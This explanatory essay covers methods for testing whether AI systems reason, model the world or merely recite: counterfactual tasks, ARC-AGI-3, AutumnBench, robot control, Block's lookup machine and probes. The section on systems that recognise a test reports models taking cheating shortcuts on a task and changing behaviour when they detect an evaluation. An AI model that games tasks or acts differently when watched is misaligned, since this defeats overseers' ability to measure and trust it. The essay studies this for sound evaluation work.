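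*Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) tested language models on 11 tasks with the usual rules changed. *A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023) describes the idea as keeping the task and the input fixed while changing the world in which the answer has to be true. GPT-4, Claude and PaLM-2 showed some general ability but often relied on procedures that suited only the usual rules. Models that did better under the usual rules mostly did better under the altered ones too, so *Reasoning or Reciting?* treats reasoning and reciting as two ends of a continuum. One exception was spatial reasoning, where GPT-4 had the best score under the usual rules but the largest drop under the altered ones.

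More recent models still fail such tests, though sometimes for other reasons. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), models had to work out the laws of invented physical worlds, restate them in a usable form and make predictions. Claude Opus 4.7 passed three of five trials, GPT-5.5 two and Gemini 3.1 Pro one. Claude inferred the laws correctly every time, but in both trials it failed, it dropped or distorted a law when restating them. In 45 numerical predictions, no model made the mistake of getting the direction of a change right but taking its size from ordinary physics.

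Five trials per model are too few to rank the models. If four passes were distributed at random among two models' ten trials, a split of three to one or more uneven would occur about 52% of the time. The record of where each model failed is more useful than the totals.

Everyday questions can also depend on a consequence that nobody states. Someone who asks whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash needs to take the car. *BrainBench* (2026) collects questions with similar traps. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.3% when it reasoned first, GPT-5.4 scored 70.7% without reasoning first, and the much older GPT-4o scored 39.7%. GPT-4o scored 87% on questions about rapid growth, which resemble well-known puzzles about doubling lily pads, but 0% on questions about unstated physical constraints. A high score on one kind of question may therefore reflect familiarity with similar puzzles.

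### Running the test

The tester should start with premises whose consequences anyone can work out, such as family relations, routes or the rules of a game. Each question needs either a single right answer or a complete list of them, and the tester should record how many steps of reasoning it takes.

The tester then has to check that the system has not already seen the consequence. The tester can use invented names, or ask the questions before supplying the premises, when a system that has not seen the consequence should do no better than chance. If the items use real facts, the tester can make a second version of each with invented names and compare the scores. *MemoReason* (2026) points out that many earlier comparisons used different passages or questions for the two versions, so one set may have been harder. It keeps the task fixed and changes only how familiar the names are.

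Answers can also leak in during training. In Chaudhry and colleagues' experiments, a rival method that generated extra training sentences seemed to help with reversals, most likely because some of those sentences repeated the test questions. The benefit vanished on a second set of facts that had no generated sentences. Rewarding a model for its reasoning carries a similar risk, because the reasoning may mention held-out facts and the reward will reinforce them. Chaudhry and colleagues gave each set of facts its own opening phrase to keep the model from mixing up the sets.

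Putting the premises in the prompt makes the test easier, as the reversal experiments showed, so a report should say where the premises were.

Each question should come in several wordings. Berglund and colleagues suspected that small changes to their prompt could raise GPT-4's score, although Calderon and colleagues found no significant difference between questions close to Wikipedia's wording and more natural ones. Calderon and colleagues' scoring rule is a good one to follow. They asked each question eight times and counted it as passed if more than half the answers were right. They counted a fact as stored if the model passed at least one question that supplied the original passage, and as known only if it passed all four questions without the passage, two direct and two reverse.

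The tester needs to score the premises separately from the consequences. Suppose a system gets 65 of 100 consequences right. If it could state all the premises in 80 cases and drew the correct consequence in 60 of those, its rate of inference is $60/80 = 75\%$. It also got 5 of the other 20 right without stating all the premises, which suggests it can guess or recite about a quarter of the answers. To apply the tracking condition, the tester can change one premise and see whether the system's conclusion changes with it.

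Finally, people should answer the same questions under the same conditions, so that readers can judge how good a system's score is. *Watson & Holmes* (2026) did this with cases from a detective game. The average person scored 1.43, and the best player scored 1.80. GPT-5 at a high reasoning setting scored 2.11 and GPT-4o scored 1.10, which the study places at about the 98th and 15th percentiles of people.

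## Testing the system in an unfamiliar environment

In an unfamiliar environment, the system has to find the relevant facts itself, whereas a tester who asks what follows from a set of facts has already chosen them. Suppose room 4 of the corridor contains a button that swaps the effects of L and R. A system can learn this in two moves by pressing the button and then trying L, but it will never learn it by only walking up and down, however well it reasons.

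Exploring an unfamiliar environment is a stronger test than answering questions, because the system can't recite rules it has never encountered and must choose experiments that distinguish between possible rules. The tester can then set a task the system hasn't practised, since a system that has learned to reach one room may know only that route. Failures are harder to interpret, though, because the system may have explored badly or drawn the wrong conclusions from good exploration. To separate these causes, the tester can give the system a record of someone else's thorough exploration and set the same task again.

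### Exploring without a goal

Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, propose a procedure of this kind called WorldTest. The system first explores an environment with no goal and no reward. It can reset everything to the starting position whenever it likes, and it decides when to stop. The tester then turns the environment $M$ into a test,

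$$\tau(M, \xi) = (M', R, H),$$

where $M'$ is a modified environment, $R$ a scoring rule and $H$ the number of steps allowed. The system knows in advance what kind of test to expect but not the details, $\xi$, which the tester draws at random. Only behaviour in $M'$ counts towards the score, so people and programs of any design can take the same test.

AutumnBench applies this procedure to 43 small grid worlds, including simulations of plant growth and the game Nim. In 17 of them, the same action can have different results. Each world has three tasks:

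- **Hidden frames:** The system watches a partly covered recording and picks which of six pictures completes the last frame.
- **Change detection:** One rule changes while the system is acting, and it has to report the earliest step where the change shows. A late answer earns part marks and an early one earns none.
- **Planning:** The system has to bring part of the grid into a given arrangement, and can no longer reset.

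Warrier and colleagues tested 517 people and five models from 2025, including o3, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The human score was close to the maximum and higher than every model's in every world and on all three tasks.

But that score is the 80th percentile among the 20 people who tried each problem, not a typical person's score. The team chose it to reduce the effect of people who made little effort. On a problem marked right or wrong, about five successes in 20 are enough for full marks. If all 20 people guessed among six pictures, at least five of them would be right about 23% of the time. Each model had only one attempt. The gap between models and typical people was therefore probably smaller than the published gap.

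The records of how people and models explored are more informative. People reset at least once in every world, whereas Claude 4 Sonnet never reset in 31 of the 43 worlds. People also tended to repeat much the same actions after a reset. The overlap between actions before and after a reset averaged 0.64 for people and between 0.19 and 0.36 for the models, where 1 means an identical sequence. Repeating a sequence with one change is a good way to find out what the change does. Warrier and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that resetting caused the better scores.

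People also waited more than the models did, but this difference may come from the interface. The display people used advanced automatically three to eight times a second and recorded a wait whenever someone did nothing, while the models had no clock.

### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes 135 games, 110 of them private. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and has at most five keys, an undo button and the ability to click on a cell. The player gets no instructions on what the keys do or what counts as winning. Later levels combine rules from earlier ones. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols, and kept a game only if at least two of ten people finished it on their first try.

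The score depends on how many actions the player needs. If a typical person who completes level $l$ takes $h_l$ actions and the system takes $a_l$, the system's score for that level is

$$S_l = \min\left(1.15, \frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2.$$

A system that takes twice as many actions as the person on a level gets 25% for it. Reasoning and calculations don't count as actions. In a game with five levels, level 1 has a weight of 1/15 and level 5 a weight of 5/15, and the total score cannot exceed the combined weight of the levels completed. A system that completes all five levels but takes twice as many actions as the person on each scores 25%, while one that matches the person on the first three and then gets stuck scores 40%. A tester who wants to know whether a system worked out the rules should therefore also look at which levels it completed.

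In March 2026 every leading model scored below 1%. By November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100.00%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. Some smaller recent models, such as Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.82%, still did badly.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in one set of runs, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This is good evidence that it worked out the rules, because blind trial and error would take far more actions. It also wrote notes in a compact code of its own. One note recorded the turn, the player's coordinates, and that the player was facing west and carrying nothing. A tester can compare such notes with the true state of the game to check the model's state tracking directly from outputs alone.

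Given these results, current models would probably also do much better on AutumnBench than the 2025 models did. But unlike AutumnBench, ARC-AGI-3 tests what the system has learned on further levels of the same game rather than on a different kind of task, and its games contain no chance events.

A tester must also check how unfamiliar the games are to the model. The ARC Prize Foundation suspects that developers have trained models, perhaps unintentionally, on material like its two earlier benchmarks. For example, Gemini 3 correctly matched numbers to colours in its reasoning, although its prompt had not explained which number stood for which colour. The private ARC-AGI-3 games differ from the public ones by design, but developers could still train a model on thousands of games in a similar style.

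### Memory, budgets and human help

GPT-6 Astra's score depended heavily on its harness, the software that connects a model to a task and controls what information it receives and keeps. ARC Prize's standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. A second harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
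|---|---|---|
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The model and the games were the same with both harnesses, so a tester who saw only the 17.5% score would have badly underestimated what the model could learn. Which harness is fair depends on what the tester wants to know. The standard one puts all models under the same conditions, while the other is closer to how people use the model. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the benchmark's co-creator François Chollet accepts general-purpose settings if testers report them and their cost, but not harnesses built for the benchmark.

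Harnesses built for the benchmark can contain their designers' knowledge of the games. In one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% alone and 97.1% with a harness from Duke University, while in another it scored 0% with or without the harness. Designers can study the public games, so a perfect score on those is especially weak evidence. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a system called Tycho at 100%, but the ARC Prize Foundation released a program that gets 100% by replaying human moves.

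The limit on actions can also hide learning. Official tests stop a system once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level. *ARC-AGI-3* calls the effect on scores negligible, since finishing that slowly would earn at most 4% for the level. But a system that runs out of actions on level 2 never reaches levels 3 to 5, which carry 80% of the weight. A slow learner can therefore get the same zero as a system that would never have worked out the rules.

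Finally, the interface can make a task harder for one kind of player than for another. People saw AutumnBench's worlds as moving pictures, whereas the models read lists of colour names. A tester can check for this by asking the system to describe a few frames before it starts exploring.

### When the output is itself a scene

Some systems generate the environment instead of exploring it. An interactive video generator, such as Google's Genie 3, starts from a picture or description and produces new frames as the user moves around. If the user looks at a red door, turns away and turns back, the door should still be there.

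*SceneMemBench* (Si, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight generators this way. In some cases the camera returned to a view it had already shown. In others it looked back at the same scene from a new position, so copying an old frame was not enough. A language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, compared the first view with the last and scored each pair from 0 to 1. The table shows four of the generators.

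| Generator | Same scene, old view | Same scene, new view | Layout, old view | Layout, new view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genie 3 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| HY-WorldPlay | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| Happy Oyster | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.34 |
| Matrix-Game 3.5 | 0.68 | 0.24 | 0.53 | 0.13 |

The generators often reproduced something recognisable but got its spatial arrangement wrong. A generator that retained the scene may still have scored low because it turned the camera too far or because its pictures deteriorated along the way. Si and colleagues therefore ran a second test on the six generators with public weights. They gave each one a correct recording of the journey up to the final turn, so it had to generate only the rest. Matrix-Game 3.5 now had the best average layout scores for new viewpoints, so much of its earlier trouble probably came from the journey. The second test did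 not include Genie 3, so the cause of its lower layout score is unclear.

Generators can also score well on consistency by doing very little. *MemoBench* (2026) tested whether objects reappeared after leaving the picture, and no model scored above 0.6. Models without camera controls still scored well on consistency because their videos hardly moved. The compression test has the same weakness, since a system can pass it by treating all histories alike. *R2M-Bench* (2026) partly corrects for this by comparing the match between two visits with the match between other frames of the same video, but it warns that even a high score doesn't prove that the generator has recovered the same place.

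The scenes in *SceneMemBench* are static, so its results say little about physical law. In a scene with a burning candle, a generator that restored the old view exactly would be wrong, because the candle should be shorter. To test a law, the tester can measure movement across frames. A ball dropped from rest falls a distance of $\frac{1}{2}gt^2$ in time $t$ if air resistance is small, so in successive equal intervals it covers distances in the ratio

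$$1 : 3 : 5 : 7.$$

If a still camera views the fall from the side, the tester can check this without knowing the scale of the picture. Placing a screen across part of the path also tests object permanence, because the ball has to reappear at the right time and in the right place.

A generator could imitate ordinary falls from its training videos, so the tester should also change the conditions. If gravity is a sixth as strong, a fall from the same height should take $\sqrt{6} \approx 2.4$ times as long. Rare events deserve particular attention because, as *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* points out, dangerous failures and unusual faults may never appear in the training data.

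### Language models that control bodies

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) had general-purpose language models control a simulated humanoid robot on ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practised every task five times and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then faced ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and task details, so it couldn't succeed just by replaying its practice runs.

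The Chinese news report *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (量子位, 2026) describes a test by the robotics company XDOF in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra controlled two real robot arms. The model succeeded in 41.2% of attempts across 16 tasks, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. It also tied a knot and unfolded a T-shirt, which no earlier model had managed in this test. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (Playground, 2026) ranks language models first and second on its index of robot control, ahead of systems designed for robots, although most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

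These results count to some extent against the strongest embodied accounts, such as Dreyfus's, because a model that learned mainly from human-made data can now tie a knot with robot arms. They don't refute weaker versions. The model had arms to control during the test, and much of what it already knew came from people with bodies. The results also don't show that it generalises as people do, since it failed in more than half its attempts.

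The tester also has to find out which part of the system has the skill. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* reports that earlier models mostly failed when they controlled a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller that could already move the robot. If such a controller keeps the robot upright, success is evidence that the whole system can balance, but not that the language model can. Running the controller with a very simple set of instructions in place of the language model would show how much the model adds.

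### Whether learning to predict helps an agent act

Developers sometimes train agents to predict the observation that follows an action, expecting a better model of the world to lead to better choices. In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model, on household tasks described in text. They rewarded one version of the model for predicting the true next observation, a second for predicting an observation from some other moment, and a third at random. The table gives the results.

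| Training | Correct predictions | Success in one attempt | Success within 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 11.5% | 56.2% |
| True observations | 57.0% | 37.3% | 83.9% |
| Wrong observations | 27.3% | 34.6% | 83.2% |
| Random rewards | 52.8% | 30.4% | 87.2% |

When the model chose from a list of possible actions, training on true observations raised its single-attempt success rate by 25.8 percentage points, and training on wrong ones raised it by 23.1, even though the wrong observations made the model's predictions far worse. When the model had to write its own actions, it succeeded 9.0% of the time after training on true observations, 14.5% after training on wrong ones, and 14.3% after training with random rewards.

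Most of the improvement therefore came from something other than accurate prediction. All three trained versions repeated themselves less, issued fewer failed commands and considered more alternatives before acting. Che and colleagues found a similarly weak link between accurate prediction and success in ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, but success rates there were below 2%, too low to give a good estimate of the effect's size. The main experiments also used only one small model, and larger ones might make better use of what they learn.

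In Detkov and Thomson's experiments, by contrast, more accurate predictions led to better routes. But their planners chose each move by searching through those predictions, whereas Che and colleagues' agents could act without using any predictions. A tester who wants to credit an agent's success to its world model should therefore measure the accuracy of the model's predictions separately, then change a prediction and see whether the agent's choice changes too.

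## Judging what a pass or a failure shows

Che and colleagues' agents became better at household tasks even when training made their predictions worse. Someone who saw only their success rates could easily have concluded that their model of the world had improved. A system can pass a test without the knowledge being tested, or fail despite having it, so anyone judging a result has to ask what else could have produced it and how likely that was.

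### A machine that stores every reply

In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and tries to work out which is which. Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, describes a machine that could pass for an hour without thinking. People can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour. A large team of programmers lists all those in which one side's replies make sense, writing the replies as one particular person would, such as Block's Aunt Bertha. The machine then works as follows:

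1. The judge types a sentence, A.
2. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
3. The judge types another sentence, C.
4. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its next sentence.

Block says this machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every clever reply. He compares it to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The games may be brilliant, but they show nothing about the copier's skill. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it. He accepts that Martians who think by quite different means from humans could be intelligent.

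An obvious objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block supposes that there are $10^{15}$ meaningful sentences of twenty words and that an hour's conversation contains 100 of them. The number of possible conversations is then

$$(10^{15})^{100} = 10^{1500},$$

which is more than the number of particles in the universe. Block answers that he is attacking a definition, which equates intelligence with the capacity to reply sensibly to anything, and that one conceivable counterexample is enough to refute a definition. That is a good answer, but a tester has a different problem, which is to explain the behaviour of a system that fits in a data centre.

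The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested amending the definition to require that an intelligent system also avoid a search that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Block replies that this concedes his own view, because it sets a condition on what happens inside the system. Block is right, but a tester can often check this condition without looking inside, by finding out how much the system could store.

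Suppose, for illustration, that a domain has $10^{15}$ possible yes-or-no questions, and that a system has room for $10^{11}$ answers and guesses the rest. Its chance of answering 50 randomly drawn questions correctly is

$$0.50005^{50} \approx 9 \times 10^{-16}.$$

A perfect score would therefore rule out a plain lookup table, but only if the questions are drawn at random from the whole domain, because the questions people usually ask are the most likely to be in the training data.

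A perfect score would not rule out every shortcut. Block points out that people get bored, misread sentences and ramble, so a machine that only had to do as well as most people could combine a smaller table with a few tricks. He models the tricks on Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 program, which imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words such as "father". This combination is a more realistic alternative explanation for a pass than the full table, and casual conversation is a poor way to detect it.

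*Behaviorism and psychologism* argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. Its programmers finish their work before the conversation begins, so questions about recent events might expose it. Block replies that the machine could imitate someone like Robinson Crusoe, who has heard no news for years. Asking whether a nearby pot is full would expose the typing machine, but Block imagines a robot with a similar table for everything it could see or hear. The robot would need an even larger table, but no output test could expose it.

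### Belief as a pattern in behaviour

On Dennett's own account, in *True Believers* (1981), a system has the beliefs we attribute to it if attributing them, along with desires, reliably predicts its behaviour across a wide range of situations. Nothing further has to be true of the system. For example, we can predict a chess program's moves by assuming that it wants to win and knows where the pieces are, then working out what a sensible player would do. Dennett calls this taking the intentional stance.

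Dennett considers the objection that this standard would let us attribute beliefs even to a lectern, since we could predict that it will stay where it is because it believes it is in the best possible place. He answers that we could already predict this without mentioning beliefs, so attributing them gains us nothing. Attributing beliefs to a good chess program is useful because we would otherwise have to trace millions of calculations to predict its moves.

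A tester can base a control on the lectern example. Before concluding that a robot believes a cup is behind a box, the tester should check whether a simpler description, such as "it reaches towards the last place it saw something red", predicts the robot's movements equally well. If it does, the tester has to move the cup, change its colour or hide it elsewhere until the two descriptions predict different movements.

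Dennett and Block disagree about what a perfect test record would mean. No tester ever has one, so for Dennett, as for Ryle, a pass is only evidence. Dennett also expected something inside the system to explain reliable prediction, usually states that represent its surroundings. Block would insist on checking that explanation before calling the system intelligent.

### How much a pass should change the odds

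The strength of a pass depends on how often a system without the knowledge would also pass. In the simplest case there are only two possibilities, that the system knows the domain or that it guesses. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{knows} \mid \text{pass})}{P(\text{guesses} \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{knows})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{guesses})} \times \frac{P(\text{knows})}{P(\text{guesses})}.$$

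The first fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio, which measures how far a pass should move the odds. The ratio for a failure uses the chances of failing instead. The numbers in this table are invented for illustration.

| Test | Knowing system passes | Guesser passes | Ratio after a pass | Ratio after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 99% | 1 | 1 |
| B | 95% | 5% | 19 | 1/19 |
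| C | 60% | 1% | 60 | About 1/2.5 |
| D | 99.9% | 90% | 1.11 | 1/100 |

Suppose the judge starts with odds of 1 to 4, or a 20% probability, that the system knows the domain. Passing test A leaves the probability at 20%, even with a score of 99%. Passing test B raises the odds to 19 to 4, or about 83%. Test A resembles the next-move test in cumulative Connect-4, which a guesser almost always passes.

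Tests C and D show that a test can give strong evidence in one direction and weak evidence in the other. Test C is so hard that a pass is strong evidence of knowledge, but many systems that have the knowledge also fail. Nearly every system passes test D, so only a failure is informative. A report that gives only the system's score is incomplete, because the judge also needs an estimate of a guesser's score. The tester can often measure that score by running a simple program that lacks the knowledge, such as one that always reverses the last move in the corridor.

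Leaked answers weaken even a good test. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the answers to test B were in the training data, in which case any system would pass. The guesser's overall chance of passing rises to $0.9 \times 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.145$, and the ratio falls from 19 to about 6.6. Harder questions would help only a little, because a guesser would still pass at least 10% of the time and the ratio could never exceed 10. Writing new questions would help more.

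Passing a second test with a ratio of 19 raises the combined ratio to $19 \times 19 = 361$ only if the two results are independent both for a system that knows the answers and for one that guesses. If the same shortcut works on both tests, the second pass adds almost no evidence. Ten puzzles built from one template may provide little more evidence than one puzzle.

Memorisation, like guessing, can be a rival explanation for a pass. In their 2024 introduction, Millière and Buckner suggest starting from the assumption that a language model merely looks up stored text, and then trying to refute it. They compare this to Morgan's Canon, the rule in animal psychology that researchers should prefer a simpler explanation, such as a reflex, unless the evidence rules it out. Memorisation is a reasonable starting assumption because neural networks are very good at it. In one experiment they cite, networks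 learned the labels of huge numbers of examples even though researchers had assigned those labels at random, so there was no rule to learn.

### Competence and performance

The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, how the speaker uses it on a particular occasion. A tired speaker who loses track of a long sentence still knows the grammar. Psychologists describe a similar gap when someone has a word on the tip of their tongue and can't produce it, but recognises it at once when someone else says it.

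Millière and Buckner apply the distinction between competence and performance to language models. A model can do well without competence by using a superficial pattern, or do badly despite competence because of something unrelated to the ability in question. GPT-6 Astra's low scores with ARC Prize's standard harness were clearly a performance failure, since the model did far better on the same games with another harness that preserved its reasoning.

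The distinction can also become an excuse, because a failing system's defender can always say that it has the competence but something got in the way. To keep the claim testable, the defender should name the obstacle and remove it. If a model supposedly failed because the question was badly worded, a clearer question should raise its score. The help might also give away the answer, so a system known to lack the ability should get the same help. If its score rises equally, the first model's improvement isn't evidence of competence.

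### Facts that a model doesn't express

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) measured how much more factual knowledge three language models encoded than they expressed. The study used roughly 1,700 questions about who married someone, who wrote a book, which company made a product and which label released an artist's records. For each question, the researchers drew 1,000 answers from each model, added the correct answer if it was missing, and had another language model mark the answers right or wrong.

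They then scored every answer in several ways and measured knowledge as

$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the right answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs of one right and one wrong answer}}.$$

One question was which company produced the Volvo B58, a bus. "B58" is also the name of a BMW engine. For Google's Gemma 2 there were two right answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones. Pairing each right answer with each wrong one gives eight pairs.

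| How the answers were scored | Evidence used | $K$ |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of writing the answer | Outputs | 3/8 |
| The same, adjusted for length | Outputs | 2/8 |
| Probability of replying "True" when asked whether the answer is correct | Outputs | 5/8 |
| Linear probe | Internal activity | 8/8 |

The probe gave the highest average in all twelve combinations of model and type of question. Overall, its average was 40% higher than the best score from outputs, with the gap ranging from 14% for Meta's Llama to 57% for Gemma. These differences are relative, so they don't measure the share of a model's knowledge that is hidden. If outputs gave an average $K$ of 0.50, for example, a gap of 40% would mean that the probe gave 0.70.

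For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 of the model's answers were wrong. For 9% of all questions, the model never produced the correct answer, but the probe ranked it above every wrong one. Counting only the questions where the model also gave the correct answer a probability below 1%, the figure was 7.2%.

These rarer cases need to be compared with chance, especially when there are few candidate answers. A random ranking of the six Volvo answers would put the two correct ones on top one time in fifteen. The average gap is safer evidence, because the other scoring methods benefit from luck too. Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on different questions, so it could not simply have learned these answers.

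The experiments covered only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, partly because of the cost, so the gap may be larger or smaller in current systems. The definition also leaves out related facts. A model could rank Paris first among possible capitals of France without encoding that Paris is in France.

The results are useful even to a tester who has only outputs, because asking the model to check a proposed answer revealed more knowledge than any other output method, for every model and type of question. If a system fails to name the right company, the tester should offer it several candidates, including plausible wrong ones, and ask about each separately. Success would show that the system can recognise the answer, but not that it can produce it unaided.

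### Systems that recognise a test

A system may also behave differently because something in the prompt reveals that it is being tested. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations during real use. The tests measured how agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles. All six did worse in the tests than in real use, the opposite of what one would expect if systems did better when they detected a test.

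Telling a model what the test measured made a significant difference, but telling it that it was in a test did not. A false description of what the test measured had the opposite effect from a true one. The gap was also largest for models that most often misstated the test's purpose. A low score can therefore reflect a misunderstanding of the task as well as a lack of ability.

A small experiment seems at first to contradict this. In November 2026, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat. Adding a line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour cut its rate of shortcuts from 34% to 7%, while the rate for Claude Fable 5.1 hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. But the line also strongly hinted at what the benchmark measured, so the result may fit Hsu and Arnesen's explanation. The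 findings come from one task, and the post calls them very tentative.

A model's recognition that it is being tested can affect its behaviour without appearing in its output. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that internal evidence linked recognition of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2. But cheema objects that Anthropic says little about the size or direction of the effect. A judge needs to know both to correct a score.

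These studies all concern behavior, and the effect on tests of knowledge may differ. A tester can measure that effect by asking for the same fact in an exam question and as a small part of an ordinary task, such as planning a delivery. If the answers differ, the tester should report both and state which setting is closer to the intended use.

### When to look inside

Internal evidence is most useful when the remaining explanations predict the same outputs on every feasible test. It can also explain a failure that persists after the tester changes the wording, length and tools. For example, Beckmann and colleagues found a good map inside a taxi model that had failed several output tests.

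After a probe finds a fact in a system, the tester still needs to intervene to show that the system uses it, as with Othello-GPT's board. Millière and Buckner describe an experiment in which researchers erased information about whether a noun was singular or plural. The model then got worse at choosing verbs that agreed with the noun, which is strong evidence that it had been using the information. As a control, the tester should make an equally large change in a random direction, since almost any damage can lower a score.

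A probe can also detect the wrong thing. Gekhman and colleagues point out that a probe that separates true statements from false ones may be detecting the model's uncertainty. A model can represent an answer as doubtful without encoding the right one. Their own probe had to rank rival answers to the same question, and ranking them correctly is better evidence that the model encoded that fact. A probe that finds nothing is even weaker evidence, since the first linear probes of Othello-GPT misread many squares that later ones could read.

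Newer tools describe a model's internal activity in words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one language model to turn a list of numbers representing that activity into text and another to turn the text back into numbers. The more closely the reconstructed numbers match the originals, the more information the text must have preserved. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model treated a situation as a test without saying so.

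The training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward true descriptions. A language model writes the descriptions, so they can also be fluent but wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with independent methods, and a judge should expect the same of anyone who relies on such a description.

In December 2026, researchers still could not completely explain large models. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team has shifted from trying to understand networks fully to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

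Lindsey also worries that outputs and written reasoning will reveal less as models do more of their thinking internally. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. That makes evidence from inside the model more valuable, but the tools for gathering it are still imperfect, so a judge should prefer a conclusion that both internal evidence and outputs support.

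### Verdicts for common results

The verdicts in the table apply when the tester has already excluded leaked answers as far as possible. Each covers only the range of conditions tested.

| Pattern of results | Strongest claim it supports | Rival explanation left | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the next-move test; no other results | The system usually picks legal moves | A simple rule that ignores the state | Compression and distinction tests |
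| Passes the compression test but fails the distinction test | It treats some histories alike | It treats nearly all histories alike | Pairs of states whose legal continuations clearly differ |
| Passes both, but fails after detours | It tracks the state in familiar conditions | It has a good map but loses its place, or relies on habitual routes | Vary the detours, the length of the history and the distance to the goal separately |
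| Passes both, and copes with detours and new goals | It models how states change | A shortcut that works throughout the range tested | Search for legal histories that cause errors, then change a rule |
| Defines a concept correctly but misapplies it | It can reproduce the definition | It lacks the concept, or the task format causes the errors | Use the concept in another format, with the definition in the prompt |
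| Draws correct consequences about invented cases | It combines the facts it has | It matches similar wording | Change one premise, then change only the wording |
| Recognises a right answer but doesn't produce it | It has some of the relevant information | It accepts whatever sounds plausible | Offer equally plausible wrong answers |
| Fails, although a probe finds the fact | The information is present inside | The system doesn't use it, or the probe detects something else | Edit the internal activity, with a random edit as a control |
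| Scores change when the prompt reveals the test's purpose | It can perform at the higher level in that setting | The hint supplies part of the answer, or ordinary use produces the lower level | Place the same task inside ordinary work |
| Fails in every format, even with the premises and suitable tools | It probably lacks the ability under these conditions | An obstacle that nobody has removed | Give people and a system known to have the ability the same test |
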